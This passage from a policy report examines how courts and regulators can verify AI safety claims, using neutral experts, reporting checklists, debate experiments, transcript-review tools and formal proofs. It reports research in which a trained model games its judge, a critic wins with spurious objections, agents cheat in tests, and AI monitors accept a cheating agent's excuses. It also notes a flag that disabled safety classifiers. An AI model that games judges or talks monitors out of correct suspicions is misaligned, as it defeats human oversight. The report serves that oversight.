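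| Campaign groups | They have already taken a side |
| Network security, biodefence and statistics | Fewer ties, but often little experience with frontier models |

Even in medicine, neutral experts were hard to find. The search in Oregon began with about 75 names, and screening reduced them to 31, including six toxicologists. No local toxicologist was able and willing to serve. Most of the state's rheumatologists were ruled out because they had publicly endorsed a newspaper article saying that implants were safe. AI researchers who have signed open letters for or against a pause would have the same problem.

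Pointer's selectors solved this by choosing experts from neighbouring fields. Their epidemiologist knew the research on breast cancer but had not reviewed the studies on implants. In an AI case, the judge could choose a network security engineer to examine the incidents, a biologist to examine weapons risks and a statistician to check the tests.

Appointing neutral experts who are new to AI testing works better for interpreting evidence than for producing it, because a newcomer may fail to bring out a model's full ability. The court could let the nonprofits' expert propose attacks and the companies' experts point out flaws in the tests, while the neutral experts decide what to run and record the results. People with ties to a developer would then contribute their skill without controlling the findings.

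The judge should also decide which ties to a defendant disqualify a candidate. Current pay, shares or job talks should. So should free access to its models if the candidate's research still depends on it, because the company could withdraw that access after an unfavorable report. An ordinary paid account seems harmless. The implant form made an exception for highly diversified funds, and an AI form would need the same exception because most American pension plans hold shares in Alphabet and Meta.

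The form should ask about a few things that did not matter in the 1990s, such as grants from donors who own shares in a developer. It should also ask which company's AI the expert will use to read the documents, because an expert who used OpenAI's model to summarise the evidence against OpenAI would be easy to discredit.

### Influence, neutrality and cost

One judge in the 1993 study said, "To appoint an expert is to decide the case." The study's outcomes make this a serious objection. The preliminary report is probably the best protection, because it lets both sides look for errors before the expert has defended them in public. The judge should then explain in the ruling why each disputed finding is convincing, and not simply adopt the report.

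Appointing several experts to answer the same question would also help. A member of Pointer's panel wished it had included two scientists from each field instead of one. If each expert were right 80% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority of three would be right about 90% of the time. The gain would be smaller if they all relied on the same faulty test, and the extra experts would be expensive and hard to find.

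Some judges in the study doubted that anyone is truly neutral. They are probably right about AI, since most people who know the subject well have an opinion on whether companies should slow down. But an expert with opinions can still count incidents honestly. The parties can ask about the expert's views in court, and the judge can take them into account. If the two sides can't agree on an expert, the judge could appoint two who disagree about the larger question and ask them for a joint report, since any fact they agreed on would be unusually credible.

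Money is a smaller problem here than in most cases. At $500 an hour for the experts and $150 for their assistants, the 22 weeks of work would cost about $1.1 million, before computing and legal costs. That would be a heavy burden for the nonprofits but trivial for the companies, so the judge could order the companies to pay most of it in advance and reconsider the shares at the end. The money should go through the court so that the experts never bill a defendant directly.

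## Making claims easier for non-experts to check

Experts who understand frontier models and have no ties to a developer are scarce, so it would help if checking a claim took less expertise. Developers could report tests in a standard format or supply proofs that a computer can check. Reviewers could hear informed opponents debate the claim, or have AI tools read the evidence for them. Some rules can also be applied with almost no technical judgement.

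### Standard reporting formats

A model report can run to hundreds of pages and still leave out what a reader needs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Under the checklist, a developer should report, for example, how many questions a test had, which version of the model took it, how human experts scored on it, and what result would have changed the conclusion.

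*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used the checklist to score reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three reports came out in spring 2025, before the checklist, and were among the most detailed at the time. At most 23 criteria apply to a single test, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading.

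OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met no more than 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind no more than 5 of 19. There were seven criteria that no company met for any test. No company gave sample questions, fully described its elicitation, or said what combination of results would have changed its verdict.

One omission could have misled readers about o3. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, which suggests no improvement. When the test's creators later ran their recommended version, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may not have been sensitive enough to show the difference between the two models.

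A format like this makes gaps visible, but a developer could get full marks by fully describing a badly designed test. Scoring a report also takes some skill. Two analysts usually scored each test separately, then all three authors met to settle disagreements, sometimes by majority vote. The checklist's first version does not cover uplift trials or attacks on safeguards, which are now central to Anthropic's claims. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, so the 2025 scores may understate how much developers now report.

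*Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a broader format that shows readers how much of the expected information a developer has reported and whether it is enough to rerun the test. The format has no pass mark by design, so a regulator that wanted to send back incomplete reports would have to set its own minimum. It could start by requiring the model version, the number of runs, the elicitation method and the result that would have changed the developer's mind.

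### Debate before a less informed judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for different answers, and a less informed judge picks one. The researchers hoped that lies would be easier to expose than to defend. Courts already rely on opposing sides, but usually nobody can say how often a court gets the facts right. In a debate experiment, researchers know the answers, so they can measure how often the judge is right.

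In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, judges answered questions about a story they could not read. Two AI debaters had the story. One argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, and software marked which of their quotations appeared in the text. Human judges were right 60% of the time without a debate and 88% with one. AI judges weaker than the debaters improved from 48% to 76%.

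Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and code. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy. They also did better with debate than when answering alone if the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, but the results of that comparison were mixed when judges and debaters had the same information.

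Debate therefore seems most useful when the debaters can point to evidence that the judge has not seen but can check. It could help a court if both sides had read a developer's internal emails, because the judge can confirm that an email contains the words a lawyer quotes. Quotations would be much less help in settling whether a virology test predicts success in a real laboratory.

Later experiments in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested whether debate could correct the existing beliefs of people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser reduced it by 1.3%. After a debate, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for the human participants.

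*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. About half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. The table compares some of the paper's results with results from 2024.

| Experiment | Judge | Without or before debate | After debate |
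|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden story, 2024 | People | 60% | 88% |
| Hidden story, 2024 | Weaker AI models | 48% | 76% |
| Science and technology, 2026 | People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology, 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Science and technology, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The human judges in the 2026 study improved, but they were still wrong about 42% of the time on questions with two possible answers. Groups did somewhat better, with weighted voting raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. A single adviser did not help. Claude Sonnet 4's drop in accuracy may be due to chance, but in most settings debate gave weaker AI judges no gain comparable to the human judges' gain.

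Discussion among AI judges could also make their answers worse. In panels of similar judges, a minority that began with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority that began with the wrong one. Carro and colleagues found the opposite in more varied panels.

The debaters can also learn to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its answers. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to get wrong answers accepted. When a critic attacked each solution, the judge stayed reliable for longer. But in early runs without word limits, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but sometimes cut useful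 explanations short. The paper also discusses a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

Judges limit the length of lawyers' written arguments for practical reasons, and these results suggest another reason. They also suggest that debate has limits against very capable systems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study of four oversight games in which debate worked best, but every method became less effective as the supervised system got stronger.

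No published experiment seems to have had officials judge a debate about a developer's safety claim. Such a debate would need an opponent who has both the skill to attack the claim and access to the developer's evidence. A regulator who hears only from the developer is in much the same position as a judge with a single adviser, and having a single adviser did not improve people's accuracy in either the 2025 or the 2026 experiment.

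### AI tools that read the evidence

CAISI uses AI reviewers to search its test transcripts, and has warned that checking a few by hand may miss rare behaviour such as cheating. If an agent cheats in one run out of 1,000, someone who reads 50 random transcripts has about a 5% chance of seeing it.

AI tools can read every transcript from a test. *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026), by Transluce, a nonprofit that builds such tools, describes one case. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex had scored 6.5 points below the older GPT-5 Codex on a programming benchmark, so a reviewer who saw only the scores would have thought the newer model was weaker. In under an hour, Docent found a likely reason for the gap. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of its runs, compared with 29% for the older one, and nobody had told it about the time limit. On tasks where neither ran out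 of time, the newer model scored 7 points higher.

AISI released a tool called Transect in October 2026. The user first defines the kinds of activity to look for, and an AI model then labels each step of a transcript (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, *Transect*, 2026). The tool puts the labels on a timeline with links to the original text. An official can start with the timeline and read only the passages that matter.

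In one trial, Transect analysed a run in which an agent used about 13 million tokens to research and write a scientific paper. The timeline showed a lot of writing and reviewing, but the tool labelled only two of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming hypotheses. The agent may have formed few hypotheses, or the tool may have missed some because it gave each output only one main label.

The labelling model went through the transcript five times and gave about 82% of the outputs the same label every time. That shows it was fairly consistent, but it could have made the same mistake five times. To find out how often the labels were right, Pilditch and colleagues would have needed experts to label the outputs independently.

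An agent can also talk an AI reviewer out of a correct suspicion. *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision*, by the developers of another review tool, reports that AI monitors often accepted a cheating agent's sophisticated excuses. It suggests that this may happen because companies train agents and monitors in similar ways. Such similarity would be a particular problem when a developer's own model reviews the developer's tests. In the Transect example, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the work of an agent running on the same model.

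Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of such a tool at a regulator. The closest example is Elsa, an AI assistant that the US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff in June 2025 to help them read and summarise documents. In July CNN reported complaints from current and former officials that Elsa invented studies and misrepresented real ones. The agency said using it was voluntary. An official can catch an invented study by looking it up, but would have to read the original documents to notice that a summary had left out a side effect.

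Elsa ran on Anthropic's Claude, according to press reports at the time. That matters little when the agency is reviewing a drug. But if the AI Office used Claude to read Anthropic's safety case, the model might miss the same problems as the people and systems that produced the case. Anthropic could also, in principle, train it to be lenient.

A regulator could reduce this risk by using models from several companies, including at least one that competes with the developer under review. It should run them on its own computers, so that the developer cannot see the questions or change the models. Even then, the models might miss the same errors, because companies train them on much of the same text.

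The regulator should also read a random sample of the transcripts the tool did not flag. If an official read 300 of them and found no problem, the share of bad ones among all unflagged transcripts would probably be below 1%. But if there were 100,000 unflagged transcripts, almost 1,000 could still be bad. Planting known problems in the transcripts would show how often the tool misses problems of that kind.

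The funding of toolmakers also matters. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of the organization's 2025 revenue came from donations from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees, and another 6% from those of OpenAI employees. The donations came without conditions, and Transluce took no money from the companies themselves. Publishing these figures lets a regulator decide whether to get a second opinion.

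### Machine-checked proof

A mathematical proof can remove the need to trust whoever wrote it. The author writes the claim and its proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows. The proof can be very long if the claim is short enough for people to understand. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a 13-million-line proof of that theorem written by Claude. Nobody needs to read every line, because the theorem takes one sentence to state and mathematicians agree on what it means.

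The same method works for software. Anthropic and its partner Theorem report in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). Programmers already tested these libraries by feeding them huge numbers of unusual inputs and watching for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project converted those tests into formal statements, and Claude proved that no input up to a set size could cause a failure. It also found and fixed hundreds of bugs.

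The proofs run to about 180 million lines, which would take almost six years to read at one line per second without a break. A regulator could run the proof checker itself, so it would not matter that the proof came from Anthropic's own model, though the source would matter a great deal if the model had only given its opinion.

People still have to decide whether Claude proved the right thing. *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the guarantee covers only 239 test programs' entry points into the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V chip. Most laptops and servers use other kinds of chip. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof covering a whole program on x86, a much more common chip design that is harder to model.

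Even on the right chip, a program that never crashes can do the wrong thing. For example, a password checker that accepts every password could have a valid proof that it never crashes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. Both work for a company that sells verification, but their point is sound. A judge could rely on a proof checker to confirm that the proof is valid, but would still need an engineer to explain what the proven statement leaves out.

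Most claims about an AI model's behaviour cannot yet be formally proved. Terms such as "novice" and "serious help" are already hard to define for human testers, and a proof would need definitions so exact that a computer could apply them to any conversation. Whether a model gives a novice serious help also depends on things outside the model, such as what the novice already knows and what other tools they have.

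A precise definition would not be enough either. The library proofs work because programmers wrote the code in steps whose effects Claude could reason about one at a time, which isn't yet possible with a frontier model's weights. The number of possible inputs isn't an obstacle by itself, since the library proofs also cover far more inputs than anyone could test.

Researchers have proved properties of much smaller networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues did this for networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and took five numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so they could state exactly what a safe output was.

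Proofs could be useful sooner for the ordinary software around a model. A developer might prove that every request a service sends to the model goes through the classifiers. Such a proof could have exposed the flag that switched the classifiers off on Anthropic's contractor platforms, but only if it had covered those platforms. A proof about a test environment could rule out some routes to the internet, provided it described the network correctly.

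### Rules that need little judgement

Lawmakers can avoid some technical disputes by making a duty depend on a date or a number. A clerk can compare two dates to check whether a developer met California's or New York's deadline for reporting a critical incident. The EU AI Act presumes that a model could pose large-scale risks if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, and the developer's engineers can estimate how many it used before anyone has tested the model.

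These rules are easy to apply and hard to dispute, but they measure something only loosely connected to danger. A company may find a way to train an equally capable model with less computing power, and a report filed on time can still be misleading.

Even a simple deadline does little if nobody enforces it. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to publish their results within a year of finishing. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues checked 4,209 trials that were due and found, in a 2020 paper in *The Lancet*, that only 41% had met the deadline and about 64% had reported at all. They found no sign that the government had ever fined anyone for being late. But they could count the missing results without judging any of the medicine, which makes a deadline useful to journalists and campaign groups.

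A reporting deadline also usually starts when the company discovers the incident, which gives companies a reason not to look too hard for incidents. Even New York's 72-hour deadline could not have helped with the problem with Anthropic's contractor platforms while the company was unaware of it.

A rule could require developers to search for such errors as well as report them. For example, a developer might have to confirm on the first of every month that each service running its model also produces classifier records. This check would take little technical judgement. It could have caught the error within weeks, but only if the developer's list of services was complete and the rule's writers had anticipated this problem.
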